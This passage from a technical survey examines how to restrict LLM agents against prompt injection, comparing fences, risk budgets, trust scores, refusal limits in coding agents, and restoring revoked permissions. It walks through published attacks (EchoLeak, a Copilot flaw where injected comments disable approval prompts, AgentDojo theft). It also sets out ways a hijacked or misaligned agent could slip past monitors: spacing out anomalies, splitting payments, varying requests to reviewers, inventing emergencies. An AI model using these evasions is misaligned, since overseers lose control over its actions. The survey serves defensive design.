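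Banning all leaks would rule out useful agents, though it would be simpler. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" instead, and the agent obeys. The agent still passes, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine request. It fails if the attacker adds "also include the reset code" and it complies, because no email would make the reference send the code.

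The standard can be too permissive. Suppose an agent's job includes telling people whether they have guessed a secret number correctly. An injection that makes the agent reveal the number still meets the standard, because for any two numbers there is a guess that would distinguish them. Fences don't depend on this loophole, since the proof for them matches each run with a reference run that received exactly the same untrusted text.

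Relative security also doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that refuses every call passes trivially.

### The conditions of the fence theorem

The theorem says that a fence makes an agent relatively secure, whatever its plan, if these conditions hold:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and trusted software carries it out.
- The fence revokes every tool that an injection can call, no later than the first untrusted reading.
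- Revoked tools never return.
- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It can put private data into an injected call, but it can't use private data or the monitor's earlier answers to decide when to obey.
- Every call and every untrusted reading goes through the monitor, and the text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the reading.
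- A tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it. Any outside content arrives through a separate reading.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the agent treats as trusted.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing, the agent's internal steps or any refusals. A difference in the number of calls doesn't count as a leak by itself.
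- The run ends. If it might not, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

The proof compares the agent with a reference agent. When the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor blocks the call and nothing visible happens. The reference agent waits during that step. Both agents then continue with the same plan under the same monitor, so the attacker sees the same behavior from each. Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verified the argument.

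Several conditions could easily fail in a real product. If error messages show the attacker which calls the monitor refused, an injection can probe the user's private settings by trying calls that depend on them. If an injection can run a small program instead of making one call, it may, without using any revoked tool, overwrite a stored value that the plan later sends out. A search engine run by the attacker breaks the rule about replies, because the attacker sees the query before choosing the reply.

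The theorem's first condition excludes most current agents, including the office agent. In the standard agent loop, the model chooses every call after reading everything so far, so there is no fixed plan and no reference to compare the agent's behavior with. A fence would still stop the office agent from using its revoked tools, because the monitor refuses those calls whatever the model proposes. But no proof limits what an attacker could do through the remaining tools.

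### Early, middle and late fences

Dongol uses three versions of an agent to show why timing matters. Each version reads an untrusted email and a secret, and the plan itself revokes the tool for sending messages by calling Lock.

| Version | Order of events | What an injected message can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late fence | Email, secret, Lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle fence | Email, Lock, secret | Anything already in memory |
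| Early fence | Lock before the email | Nothing |

With the late fence, the agent can follow the email's instructions after it has read the secret and before it loses the sending tool. The middle fence prevents this by removing the tool before the agent reads the secret. However, the agent may already have private data from an earlier session, and the email can make it send that data before the tool is removed. Only the early fence ensures that the agent never has both the attacker's text and a way to send messages at the same time.

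Someone who knows the research behind relative security might reasonably guess the middle version. That research first dealt with attacks such as Spectre, which exploit processors that run instructions ahead of time. A barrier just before the leaking instruction can be enough to stop those attacks, but a prompt injection adds a leaking call of its own, which the model may make at any point after reading the injected text.

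A monitor can get the effect of an early fence without a separate Lock call by revoking the tools in the same step that allows the first untrusted reading. The revocation must take effect before the text reaches the model.

### Three attacks and their fixes

Relative security covers leaks, but a fraudulent payment may leak nothing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore adds relative integrity, a standard for actions. It requires that, if untrusted text can change what the agent does, every resulting sequence of actions is one the reference could also produce for the same user request.

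Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the email also contains an instruction that the agent obeys. The agent fails the test if the instruction is to also pay Mallory £1,000 or to delete the email afterwards, because the reference makes one payment and does nothing else. It passes if the instruction is to change the payee to Mallory, because the reference would have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her. Under this standard, the plan rather than the model is at fault when an invoice is forged, because the plan uses whatever account number the invoice gives. Checking that number against the vendor list would fix the problem.

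Dongol proves that a fence gives relative integrity under the same conditions as before. The fence also gives a stronger property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to account for both the leak and the actions. The paper then applies the standards to simplified models of three published attacks.

| Attack | Adds a leak | Adds an action | What the fence revokes | Legitimate work it blocks |
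| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo banking | No | Yes | Payments | Paying the honest bill |
| EchoLeak | Yes | No | Fetching images | Images in honest emails |
| CVE-2025-53773 | No | Yes | Changing the settings file | Settings changes the user wants |

In the AgentDojo case, a bill contains an injected instruction to send a fixed sum to the attacker, and the agent pays the attacker before paying the bill. Removing the agent's permission to make payments after it reads the bill prevents the theft, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill, which is all the user asked for. A list of permitted payees blocks the attacker's account and still lets the agent pay the bill. The list wouldn't stop an injection that makes the agent pay a listed company twice.

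In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email caused Copilot to include in its answer an image link whose address contained the user's data. The user's software fetched the image through an approved Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded the request to the attacker. Revoking image fetching when Copilot reads its first untrusted email would have prevented the leak. Relative integrity alone would not have prevented it, because Copilot's answers could include images anyway and an honest email might have contained the same link.

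GitHub Copilot had a flaw (CVE-2025-53773) that let instructions in a source file comment make the agent turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Copilot asked the user before running commands but could edit project files freely, including the one that controlled the prompts. Permission to edit files therefore also let the agent run commands without asking.

A fence that revokes only the approval to run commands would fail here, because the agent could restore that approval by editing the settings file. The fence also has to block edits to that file and turn off any existing automatic approval. The other solution is to give the agent no access to the settings. Microsoft's later changes to its Visual Studio Code editor are closer to this, since the agent now asks before it edits the project's settings.

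A fence works in all three cases, but a narrower fix usually interferes less with the task. A fence makes the most sense for a tool that the task won't need after the agent starts reading untrusted content.

### Design rules and products

Developers have turned the idea into simpler rules that don't require a fixed plan. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stated the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. To follow this principle, an agent can, for example, fix its plan before it reads anything or hand untrusted text to a second model that has no tools.

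Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person has to supervise it, or its actions have to pass some other reliable check. The office agent has all three, so by this rule it shouldn't pay the caterer unsupervised.

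Under the rule, an agent's combination can be fixed before the task starts, but Meta also allows it to change partway through. An agent might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is safe only if it loses that ability before it receives any private data. Even an agent that follows the rule can do harm. If it reads strangers' posts and can publish its own, it could still spread an attacker's message without having any private data.

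Browser agents are harder to restrict this way, because nearly every page they read is untrusted and most of their tasks involve clicking on something. Some products instead limit the sites where they can act. In December 2025, Google described a design for Chrome's agent that keeps two lists for each task: sites it may only read, and sites where it may also click and type. A separate check that isn't exposed to untrusted web content determines whether a site is added. A malicious page on a recipe site then can't easily send the agent to the user's bank. But if the task involves acting on the bank's site, the agent is allowed to click and type there, and the restriction does little to prevent a harmful transfer.

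### Contaminated agents and files

A restriction that lasts only as long as the context can miss untrusted text that the agent saves and reads again later. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) propose a defence that tracks untrusted content into files. They designed it to stop malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another.

When an agent reads untrusted content, the monitor marks the agent as contaminated. The agent may still summarise, classify and extract information, but the monitor refuses or holds for approval high-risk actions such as sending messages, running commands, changing permissions and writing to memory that later sessions will load automatically. The model can't remove the mark itself, so the agent regains its permissions only after its software clears the context or a check outside the model approves the content.

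A contaminated agent may still write ordinary files, but each one inherits the mark. An agent with its full powers is not allowed to read a marked file. Ordinary programs may process the file as long as they return only something limited, such as an error code. In the catering task, the records that the agent saves at steps 18 to 20 would carry the mark because they are based on emails. Next week's agent would have to give up its high-risk permissions before checking them.

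Zha and Wang prove that attacker-controlled text can't go through the full cycle of being saved, read again and used for a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the monitor refuses high-risk actions outright, so it doesn't cover an action that a person approves by mistake. They tested the defence on one of three agent frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They also report that normal work continued, but give no figures for completed tasks. The defence could considerably disrupt an agent that depends on its own notes, since most of those notes may eventually carry the mark.

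### Over-labelling and finer tracking

All these rules treat an agent as compromised once it reads something untrusted, even if the text is harmless or irrelevant. Tracking more precisely what influenced a call could avoid some unnecessary refusals.

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present, looks for this influence in the record of a finished run. It tests each sensitive call in several ways:

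1. It attaches a unique code to untrusted text and searches for the code in the call.
2. It looks for wording that the text and the call share.
3. It compares their meaning, using both the whole document and short pieces of it.
4. If it still finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the untrusted text had been neutral.

The last test covers cases like a fake company policy that tells the agent to forward all mail to a certain address. The agent forwards the emails because of the policy, but they may contain none of its wording. NeuroTaint also keeps its labels when the agent stores text in memory and retrieves it in a later session.

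Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they built around 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text influenced a sensitive call in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these and raised 16 false alarms among the other 200. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory.

For comparison, a detector based on FIDES missed 92 cases and raised 106 false alarms. Over-labelling can cause many false alarms, and this detector often treated any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence. The misses are weaker evidence about FIDES itself, because 40 of them came from four of the frameworks on which the detector flagged nothing, which may reflect how the researchers connected it. A monitor that labels the whole context shouldn't miss any influence within a single session if it labels the sources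 correctly.

NeuroTaint can't block a call, because it works only after the run. If a monitor used the same tests during the run to decide which calls to trust, a miss rate of 13 in 200 would be a serious weakness, because an attacker could try different wordings until one got through. Finer tracking would let the agent do more, but its permissions would then depend on an estimate instead of a firm rule.

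Costa and colleagues mention another approach that is closer to a firm rule. The software estimates which messages influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. If an email isn't in the shorter context, the new answer can't directly follow the email's instructions, even if the estimate was wrong. But the email could still have affected which messages the software kept.

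### A fence in the catering task

The company could revoke permissions from the office agent when the agent opens the first email at step 4. The result depends on which permissions the company revokes.

| Permissions revoked at step 4 | Attacker's transfer, step 11 | Caterer's payment, step 16 | Reply, step 17 | Filing, steps 18–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
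| Payments | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payments, sending mail, writing files | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In this task, the fence on payments blocks an attack that comes before the legitimate payment, which no time or step limit could do. But it also blocks the legitimate payment, which is the agent's version of self-revocation. The agent can still reply to the caterer at step 17, and if nobody has told it how to handle a refused payment, it may confirm one that never happened.

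Revoking payments alone may not be enough. The attacker could still use the email to tell the office agent to forward a fake bill to the accounts department's bill-paying agent. Revoking the permission to send mail would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending its reply. To meet the theorem's conditions, the company would also have to revoke every other tool that an injection could make the agent call, including the one that reads mail. The agent would then have to fetch all twelve emails at once and follow a plan fixed before it read them.

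Under the broadest restriction in the table, the agent can still find the invoice and report its contents to the office worker. The worker then has to make the payment, which is reasonable for one invoice a week but not for two hundred.

Hiding the emails from the main model, as FIDES does, could let the agent finish the job. The main model would decide to pay before it sees any stranger's text, and the separate model would return only the amount and the name of an approved vendor. The account number would come from the company's own records, as in Trident. The company would still need a limit on the amount.

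## Losing permissions as risk accumulates

A limit on accumulated risk, unlike a fence, lets an agent read a few strangers' emails without losing any permissions. But it isn't obvious what to add up, because researchers use "risk" for at least three different quantities.

| What "risk" measures | What changes it | Example in the catering task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm an action could do | The agent's actions, including correct ones | A payment leaves the company's account |
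| Evidence that the agent is behaving oddly | Refused or unusual calls | The agent asks to pay an account that belongs to no vendor |
| Loss of assurance about the agent's surroundings | Events outside the agent | A mistake in the settings lets outsiders edit the vendor list |

Risk can rise because more is at stake, because the agent behaves suspiciously, or because its information becomes unreliable, and each can happen without the others. An agent that correctly pays forty invoices has put a lot of money at stake without doing anything odd. An agent that keeps asking for access it doesn't need looks suspicious even if every request fails. If the vendor list becomes unreliable, paying from it becomes dangerous even though the agent hasn't changed.

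### From classified documents to risk budgets

In December 2004 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, published a report on access to classified information. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2004), JASON considered the existing clearance system broken and wanted risk to rise to "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". It took this view because, according to an excerpt in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*, police, firefighters and medical crews needed intelligence that they had almost never been able to see, and a policy of minimising leaks did not account for the harm of refusing them.

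*Fuzzy multi-level security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), by a team from IBM and the Department of Defense, similarly treats every access decision as carrying some risk, which the system should deal with explicitly. Their system estimates how risky a request is, rather than giving a yes or no as a clearance does. In a related patent, *System and method for fuzzy multi-level security* (Cheng, Halevi and colleagues), the system compares the estimate with a range. It allows requests below the range, refuses those above it, and allows those inside it with extra precautions.

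The group's 2007 patent application, *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2011), adds an overall limit. The organisation decides how much total risk it will tolerate and divides that amount among its users, either centrally or through a market.

A risk budget is a fixed allowance of risk that an agent's actions use up. When it runs out, the agent loses its permissions. The simplest kind is a limit on the number of uses, in which every action uses the same amount of the budget.

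### Pricing harm in Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a monitor that sets six ceilings when a session starts:

- how many times one agent may pass authority on to another
- the total damage the session's actions could do, which Muruaga calls the cumulative blast radius
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data involved
- how far the agent may combine actions across different domains
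- the cost of computing

The monitor keeps track of these, and the agent can't negotiate them. If an action would exceed a ceiling, the monitor suspends the agent.

To add up potential damage, the monitor needs a price for each thing the agent can affect. Muruaga scores three factors from 0 to 1 and combines them:

price = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

An email to an outsider scores 0.7 for reach, 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.5 for sensitivity, so it adds 0.78 to the session's risk total. A change to one user's calendar adds 0.14, and a change to a production database adds 0.88. The organisation that runs the agent sets these values before deployment, using records many companies already keep, such as data classifications and analyses of what an outage would cost. It uses the same sources to set the session's risk ceiling.

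Budgets also carry over when an agent delegates. Suppose a supervising agent has a ceiling of 2.0 and has spent 0.78 on an outside email. By default, a worker's ceiling is 70% of its supervisor's, or 1.4, and the 0.78 counts as already spent. The worker has 0.62 left, which is enough to edit a shared team document (0.40) but not to send another outside email. Muruaga proves that the set of things an agent can affect never grows from one delegation to the next. Like AgentCap's delegation rule, the theorem doesn't limit what two workers spend combined. It also holds for any consistent set of charges, including badly chosen ones.

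There is little experimental evidence about the budgets themselves. In one test with a limit of two transfers, the monitor refused the third. Muruaga also forced the attacker's tool call into 609 AgentDojo runs, and data theft fell to zero in all four environments, but Muruaga attributes that result to rules about combinations of actions, approvals and the declared task, not to the budgets.

### AgentCap's trust score

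AgentCap measures suspicion instead of harm. It gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. After a normal step, the score closes 1% of the gap to 1:

t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t).

After an anomaly, it falls by 30%:

t′ = 0.7 × t.

An anomaly is a call that AgentCap refuses, or one that it allows but the surrounding software labels abnormal. Three anomalies in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. According to Suresh and Gao, the agent loses its permissions to change things after the second anomaly. After the third, the score is below 0.3, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions and isolates it.

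Recovery is much slower. At 0.56, the gap to 1 is 0.44, and the score returns to 0.8 when the gap has shrunk to 0.2:

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2, so n ≥ 78.5.

The agent needs 79 clean steps, almost four times the length of the catering task, to make up for one anomaly. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, which is also the starting score. After its first anomaly, a new agent therefore can't get a payment token until it completes those steps.

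Suresh and Gao tried 23 configurations, changing the starting score, the two rates or the two thresholds one at a time. AgentCap isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies, depending on the configuration. Under the formula, changing only the size of the cut gives the same range, since the agent reaches the isolation threshold after ten anomalies with a 10% cut per anomaly and after one with a 70% cut. Every configuration also approved the legitimate request in its trial.

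That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because each trial contained only one legitimate request alongside repeated anomalies. The sweep didn't include an honest agent that sets off an alarm and still has to finish its work, or an attacker who spaces out the anomalies.

### Records of refused actions in ClawSentry

After a refusal, an agent may try to get the same result another way. If it can't delete a file of passwords with a command, it might write a script that deletes the file. A monitor that judges each call separately could refuse the command and allow the script.

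*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that records a coding agent's attempted actions and their targets, then compares each new call with these records. Fixed rules handle clear repeats, and a second model with read-only access investigates uncertain cases.

ClawSentry also scores recent activity. In its high-security setting, the score for a call is

(0.40 × danger + 0.25 × recent risk + 0.15 × distrust) × (1 + 0.70 × signs of injection / 3).

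ClawSentry gives a call with a danger rating of 2 a score of 0.8 in a quiet session, which it treats as medium risk. If recent activity is also rated 2, the same call scores 1.3 and becomes high risk. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds are enough to give recent activity that rating. The score mostly determines how closely ClawSentry reviews the call, although fixed rules can decide obvious cases.

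The benchmark attacks came from malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Across five combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded 33.5% to 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and 9.1% to 15.0% of the time with it. In a smaller test, removing the stored refusals raised attack success from 12.7% (7 of 55 cases) to 19.3% (11 of 57), a difference of only four attacks. The attacks were not designed to get around ClawSentry, so an attacker who knew its rules might do better.

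### Refusal limits in coding agents

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have simpler rules that count refusals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Codex has a similar reviewer for actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* give the current refusal limits.

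| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consecutive refusals | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| What resets the consecutive count | Any allowed action | Any review that doesn't end in refusal |
| What happens at the limit | The user has to approve actions again | Codex interrupts the turn |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer in Codex approves about 99% of requests. If refusals were independent, any three consecutive requests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of all being refused. Three refusals in a row therefore usually mean that something has gone wrong, though the cause may be a badly configured reviewer rather than a bad agent.

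Trębacz and colleagues stop a run after repeated refusals partly to give the agent less chance to game the reviewer. The reviewer could make a mistake on each new attempt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands. If the misses were independent, an agent would have a 30% chance of getting at least one command through in three attempts and a 90% chance in twenty. A reviewer will probably refuse an identical command again, so the real figures should be lower unless the agent varies its attempts.

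When an action is blocked, Codex receives an explanation, and in OpenAI's own use it found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. In most sessions, Claude Code receives only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. An explanation helps an agent find a safer approach, but it can also help a hijacked agent get around the safeguards.

Asking a person to step in helps only if that person pays attention. In the same Anthropic test, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. A prompt that appears only after repeated refusals may get a closer look, but the test didn't measure this. Some Claude Code runs have no way to ask a user. When they reach the limit, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent continues with its other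 work.

### When the evidence behind a permission lapses

A company usually gives an agent a permission because it has some evidence, such as a successful test, that the agent will use it safely. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties the permission to that evidence. Evidence counts only while it is valid and applies to current conditions. If too little remains, the agent's authority shrinks.

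Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade without supervision. If prices start to swing violently, the agent is trading in conditions the tests didn't cover. The monitor could lower the agent's position limits, require approval for each trade, or restrict it to making recommendations. A trust score would not have changed, because the agent has done nothing suspicious.

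Shajari's design also covers trades already waiting. Each change in the agent's authority raises a version number. Suppose the monitor approves an order under version 41, and the agent's trading limit falls before the order goes out. The version is now 42, so the service that places orders rejects the old approval and requires a new decision. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check has a similar purpose, but in Shajari's design nobody has to withdraw an approval or edit a policy.

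In the catering task, the company might have tested the agent with a vendor list that only its staff could edit. If a settings mistake opens the list to outsiders, the monitor should withdraw the payment permission. That works only if someone recorded that the test depended on the list being closed, and if the monitor detects the change. Shajari tested the design on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism can work in one field, but they don't measure how often it would miss a change in practice.

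### Small harms, padding and sudden attacks

If a misaligned agent splits the catering bill to avoid a manager's approval, its trust score might even rise, because each payment looks normal. A budget adds the payments together, but whether it catches the split depends on its units. Muruaga's budget deducts the same amount for a transfer of 10 euros as for one of 4,000, because the deduction depends on the kind of resource and not on the details of the call. A separate budget in euros would catch the split bill. It would also have to cover several sessions, since an agent could otherwise make one payment today and the other tomorrow. In a test of Muruaga's monitor, an agent got around it in this way by reading data in one session and sending it out in another. Muruaga suggests keeping a lasting record across sessions but hasn't built one.

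An attacker can also hide suspicious actions among harmless ones. With AgentCap's default rates, an agent that takes 21 clean steps after each anomaly never falls below the isolation threshold. Its score would be too low for payments, but it could keep looking for gaps in the policy. If it takes 79 clean steps each time, which takes 79 seconds at one step per second, it can make payments again before the next anomaly.

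Codex's limits can similarly allow an agent to receive nine refusals in every 50 reviews indefinitely, as long as no three are consecutive. Harmless work inside the sandbox wouldn't help the agent stay within these limits, because only requests to leave the sandbox count as reviews. Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals for the whole session is harder to avoid, since allowed actions don't reduce the count.

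Harm budgets also resist padding with harmless steps, because those steps don't restore what the agent has used. So do rules about combinations of actions. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker mixed harmless steps into an eight-step sequence, and the monitor still blocked the attack because the earlier actions remained in its history. But these rules require a complete list of dangerous combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft on the InjecAgent benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.

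A running total is weakest against a single decisive action. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raised this objection to the older systems, noting that a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect. In the catering task, the attacker's email arrives at step 10, after ten normal steps have raised AgentCap's trust score from 0.8 to about 0.82. AgentCap would refuse the transfer at step 11 because of where the account number came from, and the trust score plays no part in that decision.

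Designers therefore add checks that don't depend on the total. Muruaga requires a single-use approval for any action whose own impact score exceeds a threshold, however much of the budget remains. This covers actions known to be dangerous, but not those that look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks benign or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees it.

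### False alarms and the speed of recovery

Honest agents also trigger refusals. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks happen mostly because the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. In AgentCap, a false alarm would leave an honest agent unable to make payments for 79 steps.

Faster recovery would help, but it would also help an attacker. The table varies only the recovery rate and keeps AgentCap's other defaults.

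| Share of the gap closed per clean step | Clean steps before a new agent can pay again after one anomaly | Clean steps between anomalies that avoid isolation indefinitely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79 | 21 |
| 5% | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 2 |

No recovery rate solves this, because the rule is based only on the agent's behaviour, and a patient attacker can behave well for as long as necessary. Evidence from outside the run, such as a person's review of the anomaly, could distinguish the two cases.

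An attacker can also cause a lockout deliberately. Suppose the office agent follows the injected instruction at step 11 and AgentCap blocks the transfer. The trust score drops from 0.82 to about 0.57 and has recovered only to about 0.59 when the agent tries to pay the caterer. AgentCap blocks that payment too, so the attacker has stopped a legitimate payment without stealing anything. Such lockouts were probably uncommon in the AgentDojo tests, where agents with AgentCap completed about as many tasks under attack as agents without it.

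The coding agents give the user a way to overrule false alarms. In Claude Code, approving the blocked action restarts auto mode. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again. Muruaga's monitor suspends an agent that exceeds its budget, which could leave an honest agent stuck if the company set the budget too low for the task.

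### A harm budget in the catering task

Suppose the company gives the office agent a harm budget of 2.20. Reading a file or an email uses 0.01 of the budget, a payment uses 0.80, an outside email uses 0.78 and filing a record uses 0.14. The figures for outside email and filing follow Muruaga's examples, and the others are illustrative. The table compares a normal run with one in which the attacker's email causes an extra transfer after step 10.

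| Action | Cost | Total in the honest run | Total in the hijacked run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read three files and seven emails | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Transfer 4,000 euros to the attacker | 0.80 | Not attempted | 0.90 |
| Read five more emails | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Pay the caterer | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| Reply to the caterer | 0.78 | 1.73 | Refused, since it would reach 2.53 |
| File three records | 0.42 | 2.15 | Not reached, since the agent is suspended |

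The attacker gets the money, and the first action the monitor refuses is the harmless reply. A lower ceiling wouldn't fix this. The honest run needs a ceiling of at least 2.15, and the agent has accumulated only 0.10 in risk when the attack begins, so any ceiling that lets the agent finish its work also allows the transfer.

The budget does limit repetition. A second transfer would bring the total to 1.70, and the monitor would block a third because the total would reach 2.50. The attacker could therefore take at most 8,000 euros, whereas an agent with no budget could keep paying until the account was empty.

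The company could also triple the risk score of a payment once the agent has read an outside email. At 2.40, both the transfer and the caterer's payment would exceed the whole risk budget, so the result would be the same as blocking payments outright. A separate limit of 1,000 euros for the run would block the 4,000-euro transfer and still let the agent pay an 800-euro bill. But an attacker who guessed the limit could ask for 900 euros, and if that payment went through first, the monitor would refuse the caterer's.

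## Getting permissions back

A fence, a spent risk budget or a low trust score can leave the office agent unable to pay the caterer at step 16. Peisert and Bishop (2010) write in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that too little access stops people from doing their jobs, which amounts to a denial of service. Unless the office worker is willing to pay the caterer by hand, the agent needs a way to get the permission back.

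An attacker who can get a revoked permission restored doesn't have to defeat the restriction. The injection against GitHub Copilot worked this way, turning off the approval prompts before it ran a command. The fence theorem also stops applying once a permission is restored, because it requires revoked tools to stay revoked. Each method of restoring permissions therefore needs its own safety argument.

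| Route | What returns the permission | What an attacker would try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-glass access | Someone declares an emergency, and a reviewer checks the record later | Declaring a false emergency |
| Human approval | A person agrees to a request | Spending the approval on a different action, or getting a harmful request past the person |
| Re-labelling | Trusted software checks a piece of untrusted data and marks it as trusted | Supplying false data that passes the check |
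| Fresh session | The software starts again with an empty context | Planting the injection in something the new session will read |

### Break-glass access in hospitals

Break-glass access is an emergency way to get a permission that a system normally withholds. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can use, though not without being noticed. The system records each use, and someone reviews it afterwards.

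Hospitals use this route for patient records. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable, and that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy. Norwegian guidance for the health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, lets organisations allow authorised staff to grant themselves access this way. Staff must document the reason, and the organisation must follow up every use as a departure from normal procedure.

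Dean Povey developed the same idea into a general approach called optimistic security in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999). He observed that security systems rarely account for the risks of refusing access. His system allows each access on the assumption that it is legitimate, and relies on audit and recovery when it isn't. The prospect of an audit discourages misuse, and recovery repairs the damage from any that still happens. Recovery doesn't help much with patient records, because a disclosed diagnosis can't be made secret again, so hospitals depend mostly on the audit.

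### When the exception becomes routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system. It found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Searching the log for misuse was also not feasible, because the log was so large and the recorded reasons were so uninformative.

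*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives figures from several earlier studies. At eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used one kind of exception 54,096 times in a single month. Reviewing that month's log at one minute per use would take about 900 hours. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, staff used the same kind of exception for about 15% of all the documents they opened or wrote. A third of the staff who used it most often did not consciously choose which reason to give.

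These figures cover actualisation, a milder exception than emergency access, which Norwegian hospital staff use when they have an ordinary need that the normal rules don't cover. Those rules mostly base access on a person's job and department, but patients move between departments as their diagnosis changes. Much of the heavy use therefore came from rules that didn't fit the work, and there is no sign that most of it was dishonest.

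Reviews after the fact were weak as well. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested the patient record systems of four hospital trusts in 2014. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that the systems accepted any word or character as a reason for access. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and the auditors concluded that catching a snooping employee would be almost a matter of chance. At one trust, when an employee opened a record by exception, other staff could also open it for 24 hours.

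Even people who know that a log exists sometimes misuse their access. In a survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. The survey didn't establish whether they used an exception to do it.

Hystad also reports that staff at Sørlandet hospital found frequent use of the exceptions cumbersome. Partly for that reason, the hospital gave them wider normal access than it had originally wanted. A company could easily do the same with an agent. If someone has to restore the agent's payment permission 200 times a week, the company may remove the restriction.

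### What carries over to agents

The threat of later review deters AI agents less reliably than it deters people. A doctor who opens a neighbour's record risks a reprimand or the end of their career, but a hijacked agent is following an attacker whose conduct the company doesn't review. A misaligned agent might behave better if it expected someone to check its work, but that is too uncertain to rely on for a payment. The recorded reason is also less informative when a language model writes it, because the model can invent a plausible emergency to justify almost any action.

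Suppose the office agent can declare an emergency and recover its payment permission. An honest agent would do this at step 16, but a hijacked one could do it at step 11 and send the attacker 4,000 euros. Anyone reading the log the next morning would find an accurate record of the theft, but too late to prevent it.

Recovery carries over better to agents, because software can undo many of their actions. A company that keeps previous versions of its files could let an agent break the glass to edit one. For payments, it could hold each emergency transfer for a day so that the accounts department can cancel it, but this works only if someone checks the held payments.

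Another option is to let only a person invoke emergency access. The office worker then has to answer for the decision, which restores some of the deterrence. The hospital cases also suggest keeping the exception narrow. If the worker's emergency access gave the agent back the payment tool for the rest of the session, an injection still in the agent's context could make the agent use it too, much as other staff could open the patient's record for 24 hours.

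### Approving a tool and approving an exact call

A person can approve a tool or an exact call. Approving a payment tool, for example, lets the agent make one payment of any amount to any account, while approving an exact call lets it only pay 800 euros to the caterer's account.

Dongol compares the two in a model of an agent that answers email. In each round, the agent reads a message from a stranger, receives a reply that the user, Alice, has approved, and sends it. The agent's memory contains private data that it should never send.

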